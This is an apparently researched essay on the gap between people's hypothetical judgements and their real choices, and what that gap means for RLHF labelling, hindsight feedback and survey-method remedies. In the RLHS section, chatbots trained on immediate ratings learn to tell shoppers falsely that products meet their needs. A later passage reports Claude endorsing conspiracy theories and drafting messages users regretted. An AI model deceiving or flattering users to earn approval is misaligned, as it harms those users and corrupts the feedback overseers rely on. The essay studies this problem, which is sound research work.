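Much of the evidence that experience makes people more positive about driverless vehicles comes from comparing people who have ridden in them with people who have not. *Self-Driving Taxis Gain Trust Among Users* (Hope, 2024) reports that a study by the market research company J.D. Power found consumers were sceptical of driverless vehicles until they tried them. The company's *U.S. Robotaxi Experience Study* for 2026 again surveys both passengers and people who have yet to ride. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, cites research in which people with prior exposure to automated vehicles were more willing to accept them.

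These comparisons can show a large gap in trust between riders and non-riders even if riding changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30 out of 100 people trust driverless taxis and 70 do not. If half of those who trust them take a ride, but only a tenth of the others do, then 15 of the 22 riders (68%) will trust the taxis, compared with 15 of the 78 people who didn't ride (19%).

Interviews with regular users have the same weakness. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 users, which included a question about whether a close call had changed their opinion. People who gave up on robotaxis after one frightening trip are less likely to take part, and participants may misremember what they thought before.

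*From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about driverless taxis already in commercial service, shows how much people's answers can depend on details that a question leaves out. About 66% of respondents said they were willing to commute in one every day. But only 36% said they would keep using the taxis frequently if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of ordinary taxis, and 34% said they would not. Presumably, many of those willing to commute had assumed the trips would be cheap.

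Unlike Alexander's follow-up, these comparisons don't match what people said they would do with what the same people later did. A taxi company could do this by surveying residents before it enters a city and then, with their permission, checking its records to see who rides. Developers of AI assistants could ask new users how often they expect to use each feature and compare the answers with usage logs.

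Researchers could ask people whether they would let an AI agent read their email or spend $50 without checking first, then record what they allow when a real agent requests permission. As with moral dilemmas, the hypothetical answer would sometimes be the better label, since someone in the middle of a task may click "allow" just to dismiss the request.

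## Experiments on AI feedback that depends on predicting consequences

People who judge an AI system's behaviour often mix what they want with what they expect to happen. For example, someone might refuse a driverless taxi because she expects it to brake badly. The label does not separate her preferences from her prediction, so if the prediction is wrong, a reward model can learn the error as if it were one of her values.

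The 40-year-old woman may prefer a machine to a stranger because she values privacy, or because she expects carers to be rough and rushed. In the second case, a system that learned "she dislikes help from people" would keep carers away even after a gentle one became available. Mistaken expectations about the world are easier to study than mistaken predictions of one's own feelings, because an experimenter can know the facts, such as what a robot will do after a clip ends or whether a television has the feature a chatbot claims it has.

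### Judging a clip that stops halfway

A labeller comparing two short clips of a robot may consider what she expects to happen after the clips end. The standard method assumes that she doesn't. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows what goes wrong if she does.

In the simplest example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and the robot loses one point for each step. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, to the edge of the grid. In clip B, it takes two steps right, towards the treasure. Based only on the steps shown, A scores −1 and B scores −2, so A should be preferred. Most people would choose B, because it brings the robot closer to the treasure. But someone who thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right would choose A.

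For example, suppose the grid is a row of seven squares. The robot starts on the second, and the treasure, worth 10 points, is on the seventh. After clip A, the robot needs one more step if the row wraps around and six if it doesn't. After clip B, it needs three more steps either way.

| | Points in the clip | Expected afterwards, if the row wraps | Total | Expected afterwards, if it doesn't | Total |
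|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −1 | 9 | **8** | 4 | 3 |
| Clip B | −2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | **5** |

The two people want the same thing and disagree only about the map. A learner that ignores the future can account for a choice of B only by assigning value to the squares on the right themselves. Marklund and Van Roy point out that Christiano and colleagues' reward models did learn rewards that people were only anticipating.

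Another method, *cumulative advantage*, compares each move in a clip with the best move available at that point. It takes the future into account, but it assumes that the person knows the map. If someone chooses A because they believe in the shortcut, a learner whose map correctly shows no shortcut will assign a reward to moving left itself and send the robot into the wall.

### Separating a goal from a mistaken belief

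Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring each clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and V is the further reward the person expects from the state where the clip ends. The computer puts these scores into the usual logistic formula and fits both r and V to the person's choices. It then discards V, and the agent plans with r and its own knowledge of the environment. In the treasure example, V at the left edge is 9 for the person who believes in the shortcut and 4 for the other, but r is the same for both.

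The choices can separate r from V because a square's V counts only when a clip ends there, while its r counts whenever the robot acts there. If two clips end on the same square, V cancels, so only r can explain the person's preference.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls and come out on the other side. The method recovered the same goal from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices between two clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate 15,000 choices would take 12 to 21 hours for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was faster when both clips in each pair ended in the same place, so a designer who can choose the clips can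 reduce the number of choices needed.

The simulated people followed the formula exactly, but real people may not. The proof that the method works assumes that a person's preferences between complete futures can be written as a sum of rewards, and that she imagines how both clips would continue using the same beliefs about how the world works. Those beliefs can be wrong, but they can't change while she watches. She must also expect the effects of a clip to fade eventually, which rules out a clip that leaves the robot permanently broken, and she must be able to see everything she cares about in the clip.

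Marklund and Van Roy show that the method fails if people instead judge clips by comparing each move with what they wrongly believe to be the best one, as in the cumulative advantage model. None of the three scoring rules then reliably recovers the goal, even with unlimited data. Experiments on people are needed to find out which rule they follow, and the paper contains none.

### How a video of a crash changes the labels

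Labellers also have beliefs about how skilful the AI system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A clip of the car driving safely along the cliff looks better because the car arrives sooner. But if the trained car copies the route imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

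To test whether such beliefs affect labels, the team recruited 259 people and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and safely overtake a slower car, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one car took a risk to save time, for example by overtaking, while the other drove more cautiously.

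After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the team analysed 46 from each group. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person who saw the crash would be more cautious than a randomly chosen person who saw good driving about two times in three.

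The group that watched neither video did not differ clearly from either of the other groups. The experiment therefore shows that opposite videos lead to different labels, but not how much labellers' ordinary beliefs distort their answers. The team also kept only answers given with extremely high confidence. People reported their confidence after seeing the videos, so this filter may have removed different kinds of answers from each group.

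The crash might also have made people more nervous about driving in general, rather than about this car. Just after the video, the team asked participants what skills the car needed to learn. GPT-4 rated how safe their answers made the car sound, and the ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash. This supports the team's explanation, but someone who has just watched a crash would probably mention it regardless of what they expected the car to do next.

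### What a labeller should assume

According to Dandekar and colleagues, labellers should hold whatever beliefs about the car's driving after the clip ends produce the labels from which it will learn to drive best, given its real limits, even if that means not assuming it will drive perfectly. Suppose a cautious move is worth 0, while a risky one leads to a situation in which the car gains one point if it succeeds and loses one if it fails. If the trained car will fail 60% of the time, the risky move is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the labeller should prefer the cautious one. She should prefer the risky move if the car will fail only 30% of the time, because it is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

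They also calculate that, in a simple setting with error-free labels, a belief that is wrong by δ about one action lowers the trained agent's total reward by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, an error of one point can lower total reward by up to ten points.

Dandekar and colleagues then simulated labellers and an agent on a grid with a cliff. The agent moved at random 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and the labellers assumed one of the same four rates. When the agent moved at random half the time, labellers who knew this produced an average score of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labellers who assumed it never did. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at every rate except 10%, where labellers who assumed no random moves produced a higher score than those who assumed the correct rate (3.11 against 1.47).

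No labeller can know in advance how well a system will perform after training. Dandekar and colleagues treat labelling with such knowledge as a theoretical reference point and suggest showing labellers typical examples of the system's current behaviour. Hiding the system's failures would also change the labels, but they regard that as manipulation.

Labels based on accurate beliefs are good instructions for today's car, but they reflect people's predictions about the car as well as their values. Someone who rightly thinks the car is clumsy will tell it to stay behind a slow lorry. If next year's car is skilful, that label will be out of date, even though she still wants to arrive quickly and safely. The bootstrapped return could remove only part of this problem, because it accounts only for beliefs about what happens after a clip ends. If she fears that the car would botch the overtaking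 itself, the method would treat her label as a dislike of overtaking.

### Rating advice before its results are known

Rating a chatbot's advice raises a further difficulty because the chatbot can influence the rater's forecast of the consequences. *Foresight feedback* is a rating given before the consequences of an AI system's output are known, and *hindsight feedback* is a rating given after seeing the consequences or a simulation of them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on foresight feedback teaches a chatbot to make people optimistic instead of helping them.

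They define two values:

foresight value = the average of U(s, z; θ), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = the average of U(s, z; θ), with s drawn from w(s)

U is how well things are expected to turn out for the user. It depends on the true state of the world s, on her state of mind z after the conversation, which determines what she does, and on her preferences θ. The two values differ only in where s comes from. The first takes s from her beliefs b, which the conversation has shaped, while the second takes it from a separate model of the world w, which the conversation does not affect.

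Suppose a woman needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable set is worth 1 to her, and an unsuitable one is worth −1. A chatbot persuades her that a certain set is 90% likely to be suitable, so she buys it and expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the real chance was 20%, the hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest chatbot would have led her to buy nothing, for a value of 0. If she rates the chatbot immediately, based on the value she expects, she will therefore rate the dishonest one higher.

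Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated shopping adviser. A customer chooses among three products and has one absolute requirement, such as the ability to play 3D films. The chatbot can see every product's price and features, but the customer has to ask about the features. The team measures the result, called *true utility*, as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
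- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, if the product has the feature

In one example, a $1,475 television and a $1,807 television could both play 3D films. Buying the first would score 1, and buying the second would score 0.82. The product data didn't state whether a third set, at $953, could play them. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that all three could, and the customer bought the $953 set. A chatbot trained with hindsight said the data didn't specify whether the $953 set could, and recommended the $1,475 one.

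A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers. It compared conversations with two shops' chatbots and picked the more satisfying one, either immediately or after seeing how each purchase turned out. The team used these choices to train Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model. With the standard reinforcement learning method, training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Utility is never below −1 and is negative only for unsuitable purchases, so at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed.

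With simulated outcomes, satisfaction fell to 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. The same pattern appeared with a second training method, with another small model (Llama-3-8B), and in tasks about choosing restaurants and online courses. The effect also extended to tests for invented facts, where Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 0.50 after training with simulated outcomes.

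### Real people and simulated customers

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots. Each person received a shopping requirement, read the chatbot's answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
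|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned products) | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings differed by only 0.05, which is well within chance. Their second ratings differed by more than a full point. This is strong evidence that people can be equally satisfied with good and bad advice until they see the result.

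But the study tested only whether people misjudged the product. They could hardly be wrong about their own wishes, because the experimenters told them what they needed, and they did not spend their own money or live with a television. They also saw only ten different scenarios, with answers generated in advance, so the results may not hold as widely as the number of participants suggests.

All the evidence about training depends on simulated customers. Separately, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer's choice of shop every time. But a simulator that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios about one time in nine. The majority vote also doesn't show how many of the 30 people disagreed. The trained chatbots were much smaller than the ones companies now sell, so the size of the effect may differ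 in current products.

People may also rate advisers differently even when the advice has no different effect on their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or receive no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups. A reward model trained on these ratings would have learned about the conversation, but little about its effect on donations.

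### When a simulated future helps

Simulated hindsight can work even when the simulator is inaccurate. Suppose the simulator wrongly reports whether a television has 8K resolution 20% of the time. A customer who follows honest advice and buys a suitable set will see a good outcome 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a customer who believes a lie and buys an unsuitable one. Honest advice still gets better feedback because the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small model they were training, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

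This protection disappears if the simulator is given the chatbot's sales talk and makes predictions as if it were true. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input. Systematic errors in the simulator are also dangerous. If it always predicts that buyers of the most expensive model will be happy, the chatbot can learn to recommend that model, even though it can't change the prediction by lying.

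Customers can also learn the truth about what they bought without learning what they missed. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained with hindsight said only the $950 one was suitable, and the customer bought it. The customer would be satisfied on learning that the racks were adjustable, so this feedback would not penalize the chatbot for hiding the cheaper option. Liang and colleagues got better results when the simulated customer saw full information about all the options, but few real buyers have such information.

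Consequences that appear slowly require a long simulation. If each step counts 90% as much as the one before, everything after the tenth step still carries 35% of the total weight, and everything after the fiftieth carries 0.5%. Liang and colleagues prove that the feedback approaches the ideal as the simulation gets longer, provided the simulation predicts the later steps correctly. A simulator could plausibly do this for the features of a television. For a machine that helps someone dress for twenty years, it would have to predict how she adapts to the machine, and people predict such adaptation badly when they forecast their own feelings.

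### What users of AI systems think later

Liang and colleagues told buyers the truth within minutes, but real users may find out days later or never. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that asked users to rate a chatbot conversation straight away, and again when they opened an email that seemed related to it. For example, someone who had asked for travel advice might get the second request when they opened a booking confirmation.

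Eight people used it for two weeks. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Users changed their trust rating for the answer in 40 cases, lowering it in 32 of them (p = 0.045). One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned from one of them that it had been repealed.

This is weak evidence that users in general become less trusting. The team tested five kinds of rating. If nothing had changed, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 in five independent tests would be about 23%. Most conversations were about homework, and a related email does not prove that the user acted on the advice. People also change their answers when asked the same question twice, and the study had no comparison group that rated a conversation again without new information. One participant said the repeated questions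 themselves had made her more wary of the chatbot's flattery.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues note that the later rating isn't necessarily the correct one, because it may reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one could have foreseen it. Luck also affects results. A foolish investment can still make money, so if users rate advice by its result, a single rating will partly reward luck. Averaging over many similar cases would reduce this problem.

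A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for regret in past conversations. It used automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find cases in which the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. Even the most common severe form appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs up more often than average.

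In about 50 cases, users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many soon regretted it. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition." In about 50 other cases, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of these users still expressed belief in the theories rather than regret.

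These groups cannot show how common regret is. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if a user came back to the same conversation and mentioned it. The higher approval may also have causes other than the chatbot's behaviour, since people who discuss personal troubles may rate more generously than people who ask for help with code.

The difference between the two groups still matters for training because it affects whether asking users for another rating a month later would help. A user who sends a badly judged message may learn of the mistake from the reply, so the later rating could correct the label. But a user who believes that relatives are spying on her may take a broken friendship as further proof, and she would probably give another thumbs up.

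*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should find out where people's immediate preferences conflict with their long-term welfare, rather than replace those preferences with one fixed idea of that welfare. For example, a reply that takes a user's side in an argument may comfort her at the time, but leave her worse at settling arguments if it happens every week. She could accurately rate how each reply made her feel and still miss the harm, because it wouldn't be visible in any single conversation.

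## Trials of ways to improve hypothetical answers

Liang and colleagues got better feedback by simulating outcomes because a computer can look up a television's features. Nobody can look up whether a woman will like living with a machine, so researchers have also tried to improve the answers people give beforehand. Economists have tested several ways to do this by comparing people's answers with real payments. Psychologists and marketing researchers have more often checked whether people became more consistent or felt more certain, which are easier to measure than accuracy but don't guarantee it.

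Meta-analyses give average effects for the remedies that economists have tested most. The first column of figures comes from Penn and Hu's 2018 data. The second shows Atozou and colleagues' coefficients, converted into percentages.

| Remedy | Share of the gap between stated and real payments removed (Crane) | Fall in the ratio of stated to real payments (Atozou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people that they tend to overstate | 41% | 25% |
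| Counting only the answers people are sure of | 99% | 47% |
| Stressing that answers matter | 95% | no separate estimate |

The columns are more consistent than they look. If people say they would pay $20 for something but would really pay $10, a 25% fall in the stated amount, to $15, closes half of the gap. A 47% fall, to $10.60, closes nearly all of it.

### Warning people that they will overstate

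In a *cheap talk* script, researchers tell respondents, before they answer, that people usually say they would pay more than they really do, and ask them to avoid doing this. The name comes from game theory, where it means talk that commits nobody to anything. In 1999 Cummings and Taylor used a long script and eliminated hypothetical bias in votes on several public goods.

Other trials were less successful. Penn and Hu (2019) pooled 67 studies in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* and found that a warning lowers stated values by about 20% on average. The warning worked better when researchers also reminded people of their budget and of other things they could buy.

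Murphy, Stevens and Weatherhead (2004), in *Is Cheap Talk Effective at Eliminating Hypothetical Bias in a Provision Point*, describe mixed results. One team found that a shortened script made the bias worse, another found that a short script had no effect, and a third found that its short script worked. In 2001 List found that a long script worked on inexperienced participants but not on experienced card dealers. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, because labellers have no experience of most of the situations developers need to ask about.

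Murphy, Stevens and Weatherhead ran their own experiment, asking students whether they would give a set amount, between $3 and $30, towards signs for trails and rare species near their university. 32% said yes when the payment was hypothetical, compared with 3% when it was real. The warning brought hypothetical answers into line with real choices only for the larger amounts. At $3 and $6, half of the students who heard the warning still said yes, compared with 11% of those asked for real money.

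Even the success with larger amounts is hard to interpret. Only two students agreed to give real money, so anything that made people say "no" more often would have looked like an improvement. The real choices may also have understated how much students valued the signs, because each student could hope that others would pay.

People who are warned also learn which way to move their answers. If they subtract something to please the researcher, answers that were already accurate will become too low. In Penn and Hu's 2019 analysis, warnings had more effect where the hypothetical bias was larger, which is somewhat reassuring. But researchers measure both the bias and the effect of the warning against the same unwarned group. If that group happens to give unusually high answers, both will look large, so chance could produce some of this pattern.

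### Asking how sure people are

In a *certainty adjustment*, the researcher asks everyone who says "yes" how sure they are, then counts only the "yes" answers from people who are sure. Some researchers offer two options, "probably sure" and "definitely sure", while others use a scale from 1 to 10.

Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2008), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, worked out how certainty relates to buying. They had data on 118 people who said they would buy chocolates, sunglasses or a programme for managing blood fats, and who then got the chance to buy for real. The team fitted this equation:

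P(really buys) = Φ(−4.635 + 0.530c + 1.869p)

In this formula, c is the person's certainty from 1 to 10, and p is the share of people who say "yes" at a given price. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If 17% of people say yes at a given price, someone with a certainty of 10 has an 84% chance of buying. The chance falls to 47% at a certainty of 8 and 5% at a certainty of 5. The team counts a "yes" as genuine if the chance is above 50%, which at this price requires a certainty of more than 8.15.

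People's refusals needed no such adjustment. Across three experiments, 212 people said they would not buy, and none of them did when given the chance, so the true rate of buying after a refusal is probably below 1.4%. But most of these people were judging familiar products, chocolates or sunglasses, and they may have wanted to stay consistent with the "no" they had just given. People who refuse a kind of machine they have never seen could more easily change their minds.

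The main difficulty is choosing the cut-off. Blomquist and colleagues report that earlier studies of environmental donations matched real behaviour best with a cut-off of 8. In their three experiments, which offered programmes for diabetes, asthma and blood fats, the best cut-off was close to 10. A 2003 study by Vossler and colleagues got its best match by also counting people who said "probably yes". Researchers often choose the cut-off by comparing answers with real purchases, so the 99% in the table is partly a result of choosing a cut-off that fitted those purchases.

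The adjustment can also overcorrect. In Atozou and colleagues' uncorrected data, the median ratio of stated to real payments was 1.58. A 47% reduction would lower this to 0.83, making the corrected answers 17% too low. Koford, in *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make*, applied a certainty adjustment to what people said they would pay for higher education, which cut the values to between a quarter and a third of the original. If the original answers were twice what people would really pay, which is the usual mean, cutting them to a quarter would leave them at half the true value.

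Certainty adjustment is harder to apply to the comparisons that AI developers use. A shopper who is unsure about a purchase will usually keep her money, so a researcher can count her answer as "no". A labeller who is unsure whether reply A is better than reply B has no such default. The developer could discard her answer, but close cases are often the most informative. Keeping the answer but giving it less weight, for example by recording a 60% chance that she prefers A, would lose less information. This works only if her stated certainty indicates how reliable her answer is, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers felt just as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about their other choices.

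### Offering "don't know"

After the Exxon Valdez spill, a panel of experts advised the American government to let survey respondents decline to answer yes or no. In principle, this should keep non-attitudes out of the data. Christiano and colleagues similarly let contractors say that they could not compare two clips.

A "no opinion" option can also give people an excuse not to think. In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues reported nine experiments from three household surveys that offered the option to only some respondents. People chose it more often late in the interview and when they were making little effort. Offering it did not make the remaining answers more consistent over time, which it should have done if it mainly removed people without opinions. Some of those who chose it probably had an opinion and would have given it if pressed.

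How researchers count "would not vote" answers also affects the results. In 1998, Carson and colleagues repeated a survey about preventing oil spills and let some respondents say that they would not vote. When they counted these respondents as votes against, the results matched those from the usual question. Dropping these respondents would have made the programme look more popular.

A single "don't know" button also groups people who find two options equally good with people who can't judge them. Only the first group's answers are evidence that a reward model should give the options similar scores. A labelling form could offer the two answers separately and ask people who can't judge what they would need to know. The 40-year-old woman might reply that she can't choose between a machine and a stranger until she knows whether she could stop the machine halfway through. That reply would be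 more useful to a developer than a forced guess.

### Telling people that their answers count

Carson and Groves's incentive theory predicts that people answer more truthfully when they believe a survey will affect what happens. *Using "Ex Ante" Approaches to Obtain Credible Signals for Value in Contingent Markets* (Landry and List, 2007) compared four versions of a vote: hypothetical, hypothetical with a warning, one whose result might count, and real. Hypothetical votes without a warning differed significantly from real ones. Votes with the warning and votes that might count did not, although such a test can miss a moderate difference if the groups are small.

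In *Understanding the consequences of consequentiality*, Vossler and Watson (2013) surveyed voters about a conservation programme that a local property tax would pay for, then compared the answers with the result of a real referendum on the same programme. The survey predicted too few "yes" votes. The error disappeared when they used only the answers of people who thought their survey vote could influence policy.

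A cheap talk warning would have made these predictions worse, because the voters were understating their support. Stressing that answers matter does not tell people which way to change them, which helps when nobody knows the direction of the error. But Vossler and Watson did not randomly assign people to believe that the survey mattered, so the believers may have paid more attention to local politics or liked the programme more.

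Believing that a survey will influence policy can also lower the values people state. In *Policy Consequentiality in Tourism Discrete Choice Experiments*, Voltaire, Boto-García and Leplat asked 927 French residents to choose between redesigned tourism options. Those who believed more strongly that their answers would influence policy chose "neither" less often, but they were more attentive to cost and willing to pay less. These lower values are more accurate only if people would otherwise overstate what they are willing to pay.

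The statement has to be true, and it is barely true for someone who provides one of 100,000 labels. A developer could truthfully make it to a user who is training her own assistant, or to a panel of thirty residents whose majority vote will decide whether a care home lets machines dress people.

### Help with imagining

None of these remedies adds to what people know about the situation. Someone can be honest, careful and certain, and still picture it wrongly.

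One simple aid is to ask forecasters to think about the rest of their day. This made the football fans' forecasts more moderate, but a similar exercise did not improve healthy people's ratings of illness. In 2005 Ubel and colleagues instead asked healthy people to recall an upsetting event from at least six months earlier and consider how their feelings about it had changed. This raised their ratings of life with a disability. Their exercise addresses neglect of adaptation, while thinking about the rest of the day addresses focalism, so it helps to know which mistake people are making before choosing an exercise.

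People can predict their reaction to an event more accurately from the report of someone who has experienced it than by imagining it themselves. In 2009, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and profile, while others learned only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. The researchers compared each prediction with how the woman felt after her own date, which is a stronger test than checking whether predictions became more consistent. The second group's errors were about half as large, yet participants believed that the photograph and profile would help them more.

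A report helps most when the person giving it resembles the person receiving it. The women in the speed-dating study were students at the same university, and each date lasted five minutes. Someone who has depended on carers for ten years may have adapted in ways that a newly disabled person has not, so a labeller would learn more from several reports that cover both the first month and the tenth year.

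There may be nobody to ask about a new product, so marketing researchers have tried comparing it with familiar things instead. According to Feurer and colleagues, Hoeffler argued in 2003 that analogies and *mental simulation* (picturing oneself using the product) could reduce people's uncertainty about really new products.

People can feel less uncertain about an answer without being right. Feurer and colleagues screened 587 papers and kept 53 about how consumers first react to new products, excluding research on long-term use. Companies want to know what makes a product appealing, so they count a vivid exercise as a success if it raises people's intentions, even if buyers are later disappointed. A developer who wants accurate labels would have to compare the intentions with later use, as Alexander did.

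Analogies can also mislead. Feurer and colleagues describe a study by Moreau and colleagues of how people understood digital cameras when the cameras were new. The first plausible category that people heard strongly influenced what they expected and preferred. They could combine knowledge from two categories but usually didn't unless they got a lot of help. If a developer calls the dressing machine a "robot nurse" in a preference query, the woman may expect it to talk and use judgment. If the developer calls it a "dressing appliance", she may think of a washing machine. The developer could give her both comparisons, explain where each one fails, and check whether changing their order changes her answer.

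*Simulated showrooms* give people more information to base their answers on. In 1996, Glen Urban and colleagues described one for an electric car. Participants used a computer to read articles and advertisements from an imagined future, hear from simulated buyers and look around a virtual showroom, and then said how likely they were to buy the car. Unlike a written question, the simulation accounts for what people will have learned from others by the time they can buy a new product. But the researchers have to write the buyers' opinions. If the real car breaks down more often than the simulated buyers suggest, participants' answers will be accurate only for the simulated car.

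Virtual reality can make it easier to judge what a change would look like. Bateman and colleagues tested this in 2009 by asking people to value changes in the use of coastal land. The usual gap between what people demand for a loss and what they would pay for a gain was smaller among those who saw the landscape in virtual reality than among those who read numbers. Their answers were more consistent, but this doesn't show that the values matched what they would really pay. Headsets would help less with the woman's question, because they could show her the machine's arms approaching but not how it feels to depend on them every morning.

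### Practice

In Hoeffler and Ariely's experiment with unpleasant noises, practice on hard choices helped students settle on a preference sooner. Every student made 45 further choices, heard the chosen noise each time, and then rated all ten noises. The researchers measured the effect of practice by counting how often students had chosen a noise they later rated lower than the one they had rejected.

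Over all 45 choices, the number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups compared. Students who had only listened to noises beforehand contradicted their final ratings in 35% of their first nine choices and 21% of their last nine. Practicing hard choices beforehand gave people an early advantage, but the main task then gave everyone the same kind of practice.

The students who had practised easy choices felt surer of their preferences than those who had practised hard ones, but were less consistent. This is a problem for certainty adjustments, because warming labellers up with obvious examples could make them more confident but no more reliable. A developer could then keep wrong answers because the labellers were sure of them.

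In another of Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments, 39 students made 12 choices, each from a set of three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. Their choices contradicted their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Someone who picked at random would contradict a strict ranking about 67% of the time, so the early choices were only a little better than chance by this measure. Part of the improvement may be due to timing, since the students made their later choices closer to the ratings, and people's answers usually agree better when less time separates them.

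Hoeffler and Ariely measured consistency or confidence in all three of their experiments. They expected that preferences based on experiencing trade-offs would predict sales better, but they did not test this. They also distinguish learning a preference from acquiring a taste. Many people dislike their first beer and later come to prefer bitter ones. A beginner who practised on a few sips would form a stable preference for sweet beer, but it would poorly predict what she will like in five years. A labeller who makes a hundred choices about an imaginary machine could settle on an equally temporary preference.

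### Building the answer openly

If people construct their preferences anyway, a researcher can help them do it well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed this for environmental surveys in 1993. They compared the researcher's job to that of an architect who helps build a defensible set of values, rather than an archaeologist who digs up what is already there. Their method comes from *decision analysis*, which breaks a hard choice into parts that a person can judge more easily:

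1. The person lists her objectives, meaning everything she cares about in the decision.
2. She or an expert scores how well each option meets each objective.
3. She decides how much of one objective she would give up for another, which gives each objective a weight.
4. The analyst multiplies scores by weights, adds them up, and shows her what would change the result.

People find it hard to list all their objectives. In 2008, Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them, then showed them a longer list. People had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. A labeller who spends five seconds on a comparison is unlikely to think of a larger share of their objectives.

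Suppose the 40-year-old woman names privacy, company and safety, and scores her two options from 0 to 100 on each:

| Objective | Weight | Machine | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.5 | 90 | 30 |
| Company | 0.2 | 10 | 80 |
| Safety | 0.3 | 70 | 80 |
| **Weighted total** | | **68** | **55** |

The machine wins, as it did when she answered without help. But if she keeps safety's weight the same and moves some weight from privacy to company, the two options tie when privacy has a weight of 0.4 and company 0.3. This shows her that her answer depends on whether she values privacy clearly more than company. If she isn't sure that she does, she has a better reason than before to say "I don't know".

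Whoever leads her through these steps may shape the result. An analyst who suggests "company" as an objective may make her care about it more than she would have on her own. The order of the questions could affect the weights, just as an arbitrary number affected the prices Ariely's students offered. She may also be reluctant to disagree with an expert who has spent an hour helping her.

Defenders reply that ordinary questions also influence people, but less visibly. The words "machine" and "stranger", for example, brought some considerations to mind and left out others. An open procedure leaves a record of the objectives, scores and weights, so she or anyone else can challenge them. That is a good reason to prefer it to a hidden influence, but the record doesn't show what she would have told a different analyst. Researchers could test that by assigning people to analysts at random, much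 as Tufano assigned students to markets. If the weights were similar among each analyst's clients but differed between analysts, the procedure would be creating agreement rather than revealing what people value.

### Remedies in AI training

Some AI researchers have begun to change how people give feedback, as well as how machines learn from it. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the formula that a learning system assumes. In three experiments, they showed participants the quantities the formula uses, trained them to follow it, or reworded the question. All three changes brought answers significantly closer to the formula. A developer who doesn't know which rule people use to judge clips, the problem Marklund and Van Roy left open, could therefore teach them one. But the experimenters also set the goal of the task, and training people to express a known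 goal correctly does not help them find out what they want.

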